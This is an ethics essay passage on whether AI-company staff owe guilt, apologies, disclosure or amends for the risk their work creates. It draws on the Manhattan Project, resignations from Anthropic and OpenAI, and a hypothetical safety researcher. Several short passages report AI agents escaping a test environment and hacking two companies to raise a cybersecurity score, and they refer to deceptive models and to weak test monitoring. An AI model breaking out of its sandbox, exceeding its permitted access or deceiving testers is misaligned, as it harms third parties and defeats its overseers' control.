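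Judith can also leave more easily than some Manhattan Project scientists could. Oppenheimer told Cahn about a man who had "begged not to come" to Los Alamos on principle. He was in uniform, so he had to go, and he later ran the laboratory. Oppenheimer did not name him, but the description fits Norris Bradbury, its director from 1945 to 1970. Civilians could resign, as Rotblat did, but security officers made him promise to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife. Judith's confidentiality agreement limits what she can reveal about the company's technology, but it would not normally stop her from saying publicly that she left because she thought the work was wrong.

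Secrecy also kept the public from objecting, because nobody could ask American voters whether to build the bomb without telling Germany about it. The schoolteacher in Leeds, by contrast, can read about Judith's company in the newspaper and write to her member of Parliament. The bomb, however, was commissioned by an elected government, and a president answerable to the voters decided to use it. Helen, the chief executive, decides for herself when to release a model, unless the law stops her. She cannot say that the decision is not hers, as Oppenheimer could with some justice.

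Germany's defeat gave everyone at Los Alamos an obvious occasion to reconsider their work, and almost nobody did. Judith has no such occasion, because her company competes with several others, and if one gives up she can always point to the next as a reason to continue. She is therefore even more likely than Feynman to keep working after her original reason has lapsed, unless she decides in advance what would be the equivalent of Germany's surrender.

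The largest difference is what happened to other people. The National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* puts the deaths at Hiroshima at 80,000 immediately and another 60,000 within the year. The bomb killed these people by working as intended. If a model at Judith's company ever kills people on that scale, it will probably be because her work failed, so she will have more reason than Oppenheimer to call the deaths an accident. But he knew whose deaths he had to answer for, and survivors could visit him in Princeton.

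## What people in AI development say about their own part

Since 2023, several people in AI development have spoken at length about their part in it, before anyone knows how their work will turn out. Some still hold the jobs they describe. The Manhattan Project scientists who talked about their consciences mostly did so decades later, when they knew what the bomb had done. People in AI development usually say more about how dangerous they think AI is than about how they feel about helping to build it.

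### Carlsmith joins Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led a team studying advanced AI. In his November 2025 post about leaving, he said he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models and the written principles they should follow.

He is as pessimistic about the danger as many people who urge staff to quit. He thinks there is a "double-digit" probability that the technology will destroy humanity's future. He also thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause this or help cause it, and that everyone who works there should "face this fact directly". He does not believe that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. After spending much of a year on the most promising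 plan he could find, he summed up the plan as getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem for us. He thinks benefits such as new medicines do not currently justify the risk, and that the only viable justification is that somebody else might build superintelligence anyway.

Carlsmith also thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person. This is close to the Leeds schoolteacher's objection that nobody gave Judith the authority. Carlsmith supports a global halt to superintelligence until people understand far better how to build it safely, if governments design the halt well.

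Carlsmith joined Anthropic partly because he believes it does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. A leading company can do alignment research on the most capable models, set an example for the industry and share evidence of danger. But he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do such things when they would badly damage its business. He also argues that he could be right to work there even if the company did more harm than good. By default, people who join an organisation should expect to strengthen whatever it is already doing, but a particular job can have the opposite effect.

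Carlsmith treats whether joining an AI company is permissible as a further question, even if joining would have the best results. He does not try to settle it in detail, but he has a "reasonably strong intuition" that some of the people he knows at AI companies are acting both usefully and permissibly. This intuition is weak evidence, because he knows and respects these people, and the teacher in Leeds might have the opposite intuition about them.

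At the end of the post, Carlsmith says that part of him is excited about the new job and another part "feels heavier". He says this is because humanity is not ready to do this, and he mentions that AI systems themselves might matter morally. He does not say that he feels guilty. He had not started the job, so he had not yet done anything there that he could feel agent-regret about. His heaviness is closest to what Williams called reluctance, though it seems to be about what humanity is doing more than about anyone he might wrong.

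Carlsmith's beliefs could support a stronger conclusion than he draws. If no company should impose this risk and he knowingly helps one that does, the people at risk may have a valid complaint against him even if his good reasons outweigh it. He says he hopes to help bring about global limits, and to admit that he "messed up" and leave if joining proves to be a mistake. He thinks he is more likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere than because of the ethics of the job.

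### Karnofsky and the tigers

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview with Wiblin that July, he rated humanity's handling of AI as probably close to 0 on a scale of 0 to 10. He knew that many people considered jobs like his "inherently unethical", but he argued that they had misunderstood the situation.

Karnofsky accepts the principle behind their objection, and agrees that people should not litter because the world would be better if everyone who thinks as they do stopped. But he doesn't think AI companies all wish they could slow down together, because too many of them want to race. He expects that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from these companies, progress would slow a little but the overall result would be worse. He compares the race to being in the wilderness with tigers that are trying to kill you, where trying to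 kill them first would not betray an agreement to cooperate.

Carlsmith makes a similar point about rivals who would press ahead whatever Anthropic did. This is a fair reply to Buterin's objection to racing, at least if some rivals really don't care, but it does not answer the teacher's objection. Somebody who shoots an attacking tiger endangers only the tiger, whereas Anthropic is building another AI that its staff hope will be safer but that could endanger people who never asked for it.

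Karnofsky seems more at ease than Carlsmith. Explaining why he would try to change individual companies instead of waiting for laws, he said the goal was to make the situation better, which is different from making it good. "You have to be OK with that, and I am OK with that." He was talking about accepting partial success, and he may still think some people have a complaint against him. But he reports no burden of the kind Carlsmith describes. Wiblin notes that Karnofsky's wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a big financial stake in its success.

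Another Anthropic employee, who works on making models more capable, said in a 2025 online discussion that this work reduced the danger on balance but had about a 25% chance of being "a horrible mistake". The employee was thus unsure whether the work was justified. If it proved to be a mistake, agent-regret would be fitting, unless the employee had been careless in deciding to do it, in which case guilt would be.

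### Coxon resigns and his colleagues agree

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry.

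If the companies are gambling with people's lives, Coxon spent three years helping them do it. He cannot use Judith's defence, because his job was to make models more powerful. He might say that he did not understand the danger at first, or that he changed his mind about the race. If neither is true, ordinary guilt would fit, since by his own account the work was irresponsible rather than a justified wrong. In the passages that made the news, he discusses the companies and does not say how he feels about his own part.

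Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and is one of the people Carlsmith thinks are right to work there, replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He did not resign, and he did not say whether he felt guilty or thought he owed anybody anything.

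Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. That fear could help justify the work, but commercial pressure is at best an excuse. Marks was explaining the companies' behaviour, though, and did not use either reason to defend his own.

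Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", though Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models and Amodei wanted to slow down without stopping. The software blogger paddo (2026) complained in *I Agree With Jacob* that the remark "cost nothing and changed nothing". In paddo's view, people who keep building AI while admitting how dangerous it is get credit for honesty and keep control of the technology. Amodei had done more than express sympathy, since he had publicly called for slower development the day before. But the criticism is a fair warning against treating an admission of danger as a sacrifice.

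### Leaving OpenAI and leaving Anthropic

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and was responsible for the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had quit. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that his former colleagues "try to make good choices", but that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants, which have layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

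OpenAI had relied on releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". Robinson also thought the failures were growing as models became more capable. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

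Robinson held an important job in the culture he was criticising, but he does not confess to anything in the quoted passages. Whether he has anything to answer for depends on the reports. He has no reason to be ashamed of them if they accurately described what OpenAI knew, because they would then have helped the public judge the danger. But if they made hurried launches look careful, he would owe their readers a correction, and his essay could be part of it.

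Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, came closer to discussing himself. In a letter quoted in Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), he wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", and said that he had seen the problem in himself as well as in the organisation. He does not say in the quoted passage whether he gave in to that pressure. Shame would fit if he did, but "moral distress" would be a better description if he resisted and could not change what the company did.

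### Regretting a life's work

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. That May he told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he had not done it, somebody else would have. Thompson's objection applies to Hinton as much as to Tom. Hinton may have known the justification was poor, since he himself called it an excuse.

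Hinton described his regret more precisely in October 2024, after winning a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics. He said that he would do the same again in the same circumstances but worried about where it might lead. He distinguished this from the guilt people feel when they have done something they knew they should not do. In June 2025 he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that he did not feel particularly guilty, because forty years earlier nobody had known that AI would advance so fast.

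Hinton's worry is very close to agent-regret, because it is about a result of what he did, though he doesn't think he did wrong. But the driver in Williams's example has already killed a child, whereas Hinton is partly regretting a disaster that may never happen.

Yoshua Bengio told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how quickly AI would develop. Feeling lost need not involve guilt, but he judged himself more severely in his October 2026 letter, where he admitted having played down his colleagues' warnings. Bengio says he could have known sooner, whereas Hinton says he could not have known. If both are right about themselves, Bengio has reason to feel some guilt that Hinton does not, whichever of them feels worse. Bengio is more like Feynman, who blamed himself for not stopping to think.

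Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Bengio. In June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". If he is right, the three did not endanger humanity, and Hinton's regret, though understandable, is about a danger that did not exist.

Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm backs AI companies, thinks the guilt belongs to people who slow AI down. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that delay will lead to deaths, and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could halve that number, each day's delay would mean roughly 82,000 deaths, slightly more than the 80,000 that Judith first expected her safety work to prevent. That assumption is extremely optimistic, since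 most medical discoveries take years to reach patients. And even if Andreessen is right about the benefits, people who died in a catastrophe would not receive them. But if Judith's tests hold back a model that would have cured somebody, she has that harm to consider too.

### Should they be ashamed?

Some critics want the public to stigmatise people who build advanced AI. One argued in a 2025 online discussion that opponents of AI should stop treating these people as friends who disagree. Parents denounce anyone who threatens their children, the critic reasoned, so people who say AI threatens everyone's children won't be believed if they stay on good terms with those building it. The critic included the companies' safety staff, arguing that their work makes the companies look good. The critic said that after "the most intense moral shame they've ever felt", these people could redeem themselves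 by exposing what their employers were doing.

This resembles the penance that Walzer admired in Camus's play, except that Walzer thought his politician had been right to act. It is mainly an argument about what would work. If all Judith's old friends stopped speaking to her, she might well feel ashamed and resign, but that would not show that she had done anything wrong. Stigma would also hurt Judith, who cares what those friends think, much more than Tom, so the companies might lose their most conscientious employees first.

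Others in the discussion wanted to condemn the work without calling the people evil, because people who have been called evil are less likely to change their minds gradually. One participant believed that AI staff were committing the greatest atrocity in history, but still respected those who understood that they held "a position of momentous responsibility". That participant evidently thought that feeling this burden counted in a person's favour but did not justify the work. A researcher who worked on alignment at OpenAI objected to some participants' comparisons with Nazis, and said he was doing that job because he took the risk seriously.

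### What surveys ask

Surveys of AI researchers measure their fears about AI better than any guilt they feel about working on it. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About 17% of those invited responded, giving 738 responses. According to Nolan, the typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI.

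The narrower event should be less likely than the broader one, but different respondents answered the two questions, so the gap may be partly due to chance. Nolan observes that the 10% is close to Hubinger's figure. But Hubinger gave his for the next decade, while the survey questions had no time limit, so Hubinger seems more worried than the typical respondent.

Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 and found overwhelming opposition to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but less opposition to other military work such as logistics. This suggests that many researchers think their colleagues should refuse certain jobs, but the survey did not measure how they felt about their own jobs, and few of them were likely to have been building such weapons.

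An anonymous survey of staff at frontier companies could ask separately whether they would take the job again, whether they think their work wrongs anybody, and how often they feel guilty about it. The questions need to be separate because someone can, like Hinton, say he would do the same again and does not feel particularly guilty, but still talk about regret.

### Pay, publicity and silence

Without such a survey, public statements are a poor guide to how common these feelings are. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, of whom 300 feel guilty about their work. If one in 20 of those 300 says so publicly, and one in 100 of the other employees publicly defends the work, readers will see 15 confessions and 27 defences. More than a third of the statements will express guilt, although only a tenth of the staff feel it. If shame keeps all but one of the 300 silent, the share of statements expressing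 guilt falls below 4%.

Money gives staff a reason to think well of their work. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as self-interested, but it does not make his view of the danger more accurate. He did gain an audience when his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

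Hubinger's reply looks more like an admission against interest, since few companies would want a senior employee to announce that they have no plan for their product's worst danger. But many people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether such a remark helps or harms the company.

Confidentiality agreements and promises not to criticise a company can also explain why someone says nothing. *OpenAI Exodus* records that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, gave up shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign such a promise. He was still bound by a confidentiality agreement. In May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce promises not to criticise it, but people who had signed one before then had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, whatever they felt.

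Carlsmith had more freedom than that. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only to write about his work there, and could publish anything else as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He showed the company his post before publishing it, and the published version still included his view that Anthropic might help to destroy humanity. He also warned that social pressure, secrets and being busy might make him write less candidly in future, and said he would see this as a strong reason to leave.

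## What a moral remainder obliges participants to do

Even if Carlsmith and Judith were right to join their companies, they may still have obligations that feeling bad does not fulfill. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Walzer cites, suggested in 1968 that people in such a position might have a duty to make reparations.

Nozick thought the debt might be compensation, some other kind of amends, or only an explanation. If you miss a dinner because you stopped to help the victim of an accident, you should call your host as soon as the victim can spare you. If you damage a stranger's property while saving somebody's life, Nozick thought you might owe the stranger only an explanation, and the person you saved might owe the money. Other reasons can override the debt, for instance if explaining would be dangerous. He tentatively suggested that people owe more for harm done to gain a benefit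 than for harm done to prevent something worse. On that view, a company that endangers people to develop new medicines sooner owes them more than one that endangers people to forestall a reckless rival.

According to Chapman in *NOMOS XXXIII*, the philosopher Loren Lomasky holds that everyone has a "maximally weighty duty" not to harm others by infringing their rights. But Lomasky allows people to infringe rights to prevent a death or a moral catastrophe, as Feinberg's hiker did when he broke into the cabin. The hiker could leave money on the table afterwards because he knew whose furniture he had burned and roughly what it was worth.

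### Repaying eight billion people

Judith has no practical way to compensate the people she endangered. The schoolteacher in Leeds has a good complaint about the six weeks Judith spent helping the sales team, which added 2,000 expected deaths and protected nobody. Judith earned about $81,000 in those weeks, which comes to a thousandth of a cent each if shared among 8 billion people. She also can't ask the people her other work protected to pay the compensation, as Nozick's rescuer perhaps could, because they are the same people she endangered.

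She could make amends to them by removing as much danger as she added. In the other 46 weeks of that year, her work prevented 24,000 expected deaths and caused 6,000, a net gain of about 390 a week. Five more weeks of the same work would roughly cancel the harm from sales, provided she did it in her free time. This is possible only because her safety work protects everyone she endangered. If she had polluted a river, cleaning a different one would not make amends to the people downstream of the first.

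But extra testing would not answer the teacher's other complaint, that nobody asked. Someone who takes a car without permission has still done so even if they return it with a full tank. What else Judith owes depends on which complaints people have against her, because different complaints call for different remedies.

### Telling the public the truth

People cannot object to a danger, prepare for it or vote on it unless they know about it. Judith therefore owes the truth to everyone her work endangers, but she should start with people who can act on it, such as legislators and journalists. She should say how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, what her tests cannot detect and whether the company has a plan, and update these answers whenever a new model changes them. She can leave out details that would help criminals, since Nozick's exception for dangerous explanations covers those.

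Telling her manager is not enough, because it does not warn the people who might be harmed. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats questioning OpenAI. According to the letter, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to be quick to keep to the release schedule. The employees had told executives who could fix the problem, but had not told the people it might harm. Months later, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

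Speaking to outsiders can put a person's job at risk, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. The company had asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the attack.

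OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it did not disclose the specific reasons.

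The researchers give a different account. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

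The House Democrats' letter mentions reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones. OpenAI reportedly found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at another safety organisation. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. Until OpenAI says what information it means, outsiders cannot tell whether it punished the researchers for being candid or for being careless. In either case, its remaining staff may become more cautious, and the researchers say that current employees are already "afraid to speak".

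If Judith could lose her job for being honest, she may reasonably look for the safest way to be honest, such as waiting for a regulator to ask. But because of that danger, Helen, the chief executive, has a duty to tell her staff in writing what they may say to outside evaluators, and not to punish them for saying it.

### Explaining and apologising

An explanation tells people why something happened to them, while an apology also admits that they were entitled to better. Judith owes both to Rosa, the clinic manager she failed to warn, even if she was right to keep quiet. She would meet these obligations by telling Rosa what she knew, why she said nothing and how she could help now, without requiring Rosa to agree that the silence was justified.

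She owes the teacher an explanation of her work and an apology for the six weeks in sales. Since she cannot write to 8 billion people, she would have to offer both in public. The apology for the company's project as a whole should come from Helen, because she decided to run the risk.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a document it uses in training them, and came close to apologising for something it is still doing, which companies rarely do. The constitution concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to whether AI systems have moral status. It says that competition, lack of time and immature science affect how Anthropic treats its models, but that the company still takes full responsibility. It also apologises to any models that Anthropic has already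 harmed or wronged by its mistakes.

The "if" in this apology reflects real uncertainty, because nobody yet knows whether a language model can be wronged. A politician who says "I'm sorry if anyone was offended" can usually find out whether he offended anybody. But the apology covers only mistakes, and someone with dirty hands has to answer for a wrong he did deliberately and would do again. Anthropic admits that its methods may do serious harm to its models, but it does not apologise for choosing to build them. The constitution also contains no apology to the public for the danger, though people can certainly be wronged.

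### Giving up the gains

Claudius could not expect a pardon while he kept the crown. Judith likewise seems to owe the people she endangered whatever she gained by wronging them. If her safety work makes everyone safer, she can keep what she earns for it. Keeping the $81,000 from the six weeks in sales is harder to defend, but she could repay that debt by spending the money on protecting people from AI, perhaps through independent research.

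Half her pay is in shares, which raises a separate problem because their value may fall if she reports a serious danger. The public relies on her to say when a model is unsafe, and is entitled to a judgment that her own money does not distort.

Readers of Carlsmith's post argued about this. One asked why he was comfortable taking Anthropic shares when he might have to conclude that further training was unsafe and lose a lot of money as a result. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real but he would accept the shares for now. He wanted to be able to donate and also valued the freedom, security and help for his family that the money could bring. He said he would keep the question open and might give up the shares later.

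An Anthropic employee said that the value of the company's shares had hardly affected decisions about whether to argue for steps that would cost the company money. Another reader answered that people do not notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed, but thought that friends, status and a secure job were stronger sources of bias. Someone else suggested that owning shares could help a safety researcher persuade colleagues, because the researcher would stand to lose money alongside them. That might work inside the company, but outsiders who already suspect its motives would find the researcher less credible.

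The simplest solution would be to pay safety staff entirely in cash. If Judith received $700,000 in cash, she would lose nothing when the share price fell, though she would still want to keep her salary. If the company refused and Judith gave up her shares, she would earn half as much as a colleague who made models more powerful. Carlsmith worried that expecting safety staff to give up their shares would push researchers towards the more dangerous work.

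Many people at Anthropic plan to give their shares away instead. One employee had made a legally binding pledge to donate half and expected to donate most of the rest. The company added three shares for every one that early employees gave, on up to half their holdings, and matched later employees' gifts one for one, on up to a quarter of theirs. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so a founder with $5 billion in shares would still keep $1 billion.

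Such pledges partly answer the complaint that people are getting rich by endangering everybody else, especially if the money reduces the danger. They do much less to reduce bias. Suppose Judith pledges all her shares to a children's hospital, and reporting a deceptive model would halve their value. Telling the truth would then cost the hospital money, which she might find harder than losing the money herself. She could avoid this problem by giving the shares away before she has to decide whether to report the model, rather than promising to give them away later.

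### Working for outside limits

The teacher objects that nobody gave Judith authority to decide how much danger other people should face. Judith cannot answer this by being careful, because she would still be deciding for them. Since they had no say, she owes it to them to help create rules that she and her company cannot change on their own. She would meet this duty by doing a fair share of that work and supporting limits even when they would cost her money or delay her research.

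On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories warned that once AI could do AI research, its abilities might grow faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research.

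The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. The count used staff totals from LinkedIn and was made on the day of publication, so it is weak evidence of what everyone else thought. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees probably risked little by signing.

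Soares thought the letter understated the danger. It opened with the statement that AI could bring a dramatically better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". He pointed out that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it immediately. Thezvi also wanted plainer language but thought fewer people would have signed. Both can be right, because a letter that hundreds of cautious people will sign may be a good way to get limits while doing a poor job of telling the public the truth.

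A signatory can make up for the mild wording by speaking separately. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race" and said that people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. Geoff Penington, a colleague, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder to find.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a stronger appeal hosted by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and "strong public buy-in". The demand for public support is close to what the teacher wants. Carlsmith supported a global halt but had not signed, because he wanted to think through what kind of public support the world should require. That is a fair reason to hesitate, but participants who reject the condition should explain how else the people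 they endanger ought to have a say.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

Nozick gives an example that shows why Judith must keep checking whether her work is any use. You steal a key from an innocent third person to free a man whom someone has unjustly locked in a room. Nozick thinks you may do this only if you go on to release the man. If you put the key in your scrapbook instead, you were wrong to steal it. Similarly, officials who torture a terrorist to find out about an attack, and then file the information away, have no justification for the torture.

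Judith may help speed up the company's models only as part of work that makes people safer. If Helen files Judith's reports without acting on them, Judith has helped speed up the models without making anyone safer. She owes it to the people she endangers to notice if this happens and to stop helping.

She would meet this duty by writing down, before she gets used to the job, what would make her leave, and then leaving if it happened. She might decide to resign if the company released a model she had reported as deceptive, or if her tests changed no decisions for a year. She should give the list to a friend outside the company, as Halberstadt recommended, because otherwise she could quietly revise it. She also needs enough savings to be able to leave. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic even if its shares lost value.

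Karnofsky, speaking for himself, resisted drawing a line like this for a whole company. He told Wiblin that he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would first ask what a pause would achieve, because it might persuade governments to act or just invite ridicule. This is a sensible reason not to fix every condition in advance. But the signs will probably be unclear for a long time, and a company that always waits to see whether stopping would help may never stop. Judith has less excuse to be vague, because she can find out whether anyone uses her tests without predicting how governments will react.

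### Accepting scrutiny and punishment

Walzer complained that Weber's suffering servant "himself fixes the price he pays". Judith does the same if she alone estimates how much harm she does, decides what she owes for it, and declares that she has done enough. The people at risk are entitled to have someone else check these judgments. She would therefore have to show her estimates and test results to people who do not depend on the company, answer their questions, and accept it if they conclude that she should not be there.

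Walzer preferred a definite penalty, as in Camus's play, but could find no authority to impose one. Joining an AI company is legal, so nobody can punish Judith for it either.

Legislators could change this for companies. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the lead sponsors of what they describe as the three strongest such state laws, calls the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all". A state can fine a company that breaks its safety rules. But a fine usually implies that the company did something wrong, whereas a moral remainder is supposed to follow a right act.

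Rules that make people pay for harm even when they were not at fault fit better. American courts, for example, can make a firm that uses explosives pay for the damage even if it took every precaution. The firm may keep blasting, but its neighbours do not have to bear the cost. A similar rule could cover harm done by AI models. That rule would be useless after human extinction, so a government would have to charge companies beforehand, perhaps for dangerous near misses such as the attack on Hugging Face.

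Paying compensation would still not meet the whole obligation. New Zealand compensates accident victims from a public scheme, and Enoch has argued that arrangements like this may give the people who caused the harm too little opportunity to take responsibility for it. If an insurer paid every charge against Helen's company, the victims would be compensated, but Helen might never have to face them.

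Other bodies can question companies but not punish them. The twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to answer eleven sets of questions by 13 November and to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers, but their letter does not oblige it to do either. METR can investigate only what the company gives it access to, and the three dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to justify giving outside evaluators less access. AI researchers, unlike doctors, have no licence that a professional body could take away.

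If Judith was right to do her safety work, she does not deserve punishment for it. But she should want somebody to have the power to punish her for her six weeks in sales, and to judge whether the rest of her work was as useful as she thinks.

### Would Judith owe all this anyway?

A critic can object that these duties have nothing to do with a moral remainder. Anybody who knows about a serious danger should warn people, support good laws and avoid conflicts of interest. A utilitarian would recommend most of this to Judith without believing that she had wronged anyone.

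To test the objection, imagine Nadia, a university researcher with as much knowledge and money as Judith, who has never worked for an AI company. Nadia, too, should tell the public the truth and support outside limits. The critic is right that these duties come mostly from knowledge and influence, as Franck's committee thought in 1945. Judith's part in creating the danger only makes it harder for her to leave them to others.

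But Nadia does not owe Rosa an apology or the teacher five weeks of work. If Nadia has $81,000 to give away, she may spend it on mosquito nets, which might save more lives. Judith cannot meet her obligation by buying mosquito nets, any more than the hiker could meet his by sending the price of the furniture to a mountain rescue team. Rosa can also release Judith from her obligation, which she could not do if Judith's only duty were to bring about the best results. The remainder therefore adds obligations to particular people, or to everyone Judith endangered, that she cannot meet by doing good elsewhere.

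A strict utilitarian will reply that Judith should buy mosquito nets if they would save more lives. The disagreement is about whether such debts exist, and pointing out that some of Judith's duties also have other grounds cannot settle it.

### Paying for permission

Amends might make wrongdoing easier by letting people know in advance what will make up for it. If five weeks of extra testing can cancel six weeks in sales, Judith could apparently do both every year and owe nothing. Walzer's penalty is open to this worry, since it leaves the politician with clean hands and free to do wrong again. The blogger paddo made a similar complaint about AI leaders who admit the danger and keep building.

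The justification for an act has to come before any amends, and making amends cannot supply it. The hiker was justified in burning the furniture because he would otherwise have frozen to death. If he had broken in on a warm afternoon because he wanted a fire and could afford the chairs, he would have been a vandal. Judith had no good reason to do the sales work the first time, so her ability to repay gives her no reason to do it again.

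This shows that treating amends as permission is a mistake, but people may still make it. It is easier to make when they choose their own amends, especially pleasant ones such as giving a speech about responsibility. Judith can guard against it by letting somebody else decide how much she owes, and by keeping her conditions for leaving separate from what she owes. If Helen releases a model that Judith has reported as deceptive, no donation should count as a reason for Judith to stay.

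### Apologising on Friday and returning on Monday

When people apologise, they normally mean that they will try not to repeat what they did. Judith intends to go back to work on Monday, so the teacher may wonder how much her apology means.

A partial answer comes from Wojtowicz's example of a rifleman who regretted killing a convict he wanted the state to execute. Judith can likewise regret adding to the danger without wishing her tests did not exist. But if the rifleman volunteered for the firing squad again the next week, the convict's family would not take his regret seriously.

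A better comparison is a man whose old van wakes his neighbour at five every morning when he leaves for work. He can apologise sincerely, even though he will wake her again tomorrow, if he needs the job and is trying to make the harm unnecessary by saving for a new exhaust. His apology would not be sincere if he had turned down a free garage round the corner because he liked parking outside his house.

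Anthropic's constitution avoids this difficulty by apologising for mistakes, which the company can honestly resolve not to repeat, and not for the decision to keep building. Judith could say more. She can apologise for the six weeks in sales and promise never to do such work again. About the rest of her job, she can tell the teacher that she will go on adding a little to the danger, why she thinks the teacher is safer as a result, what she is doing to bring in outside limits, and what would make her stop. If Judith accepts another sales project from Helen in the spring, the teacher will know that she did not mean her promise.
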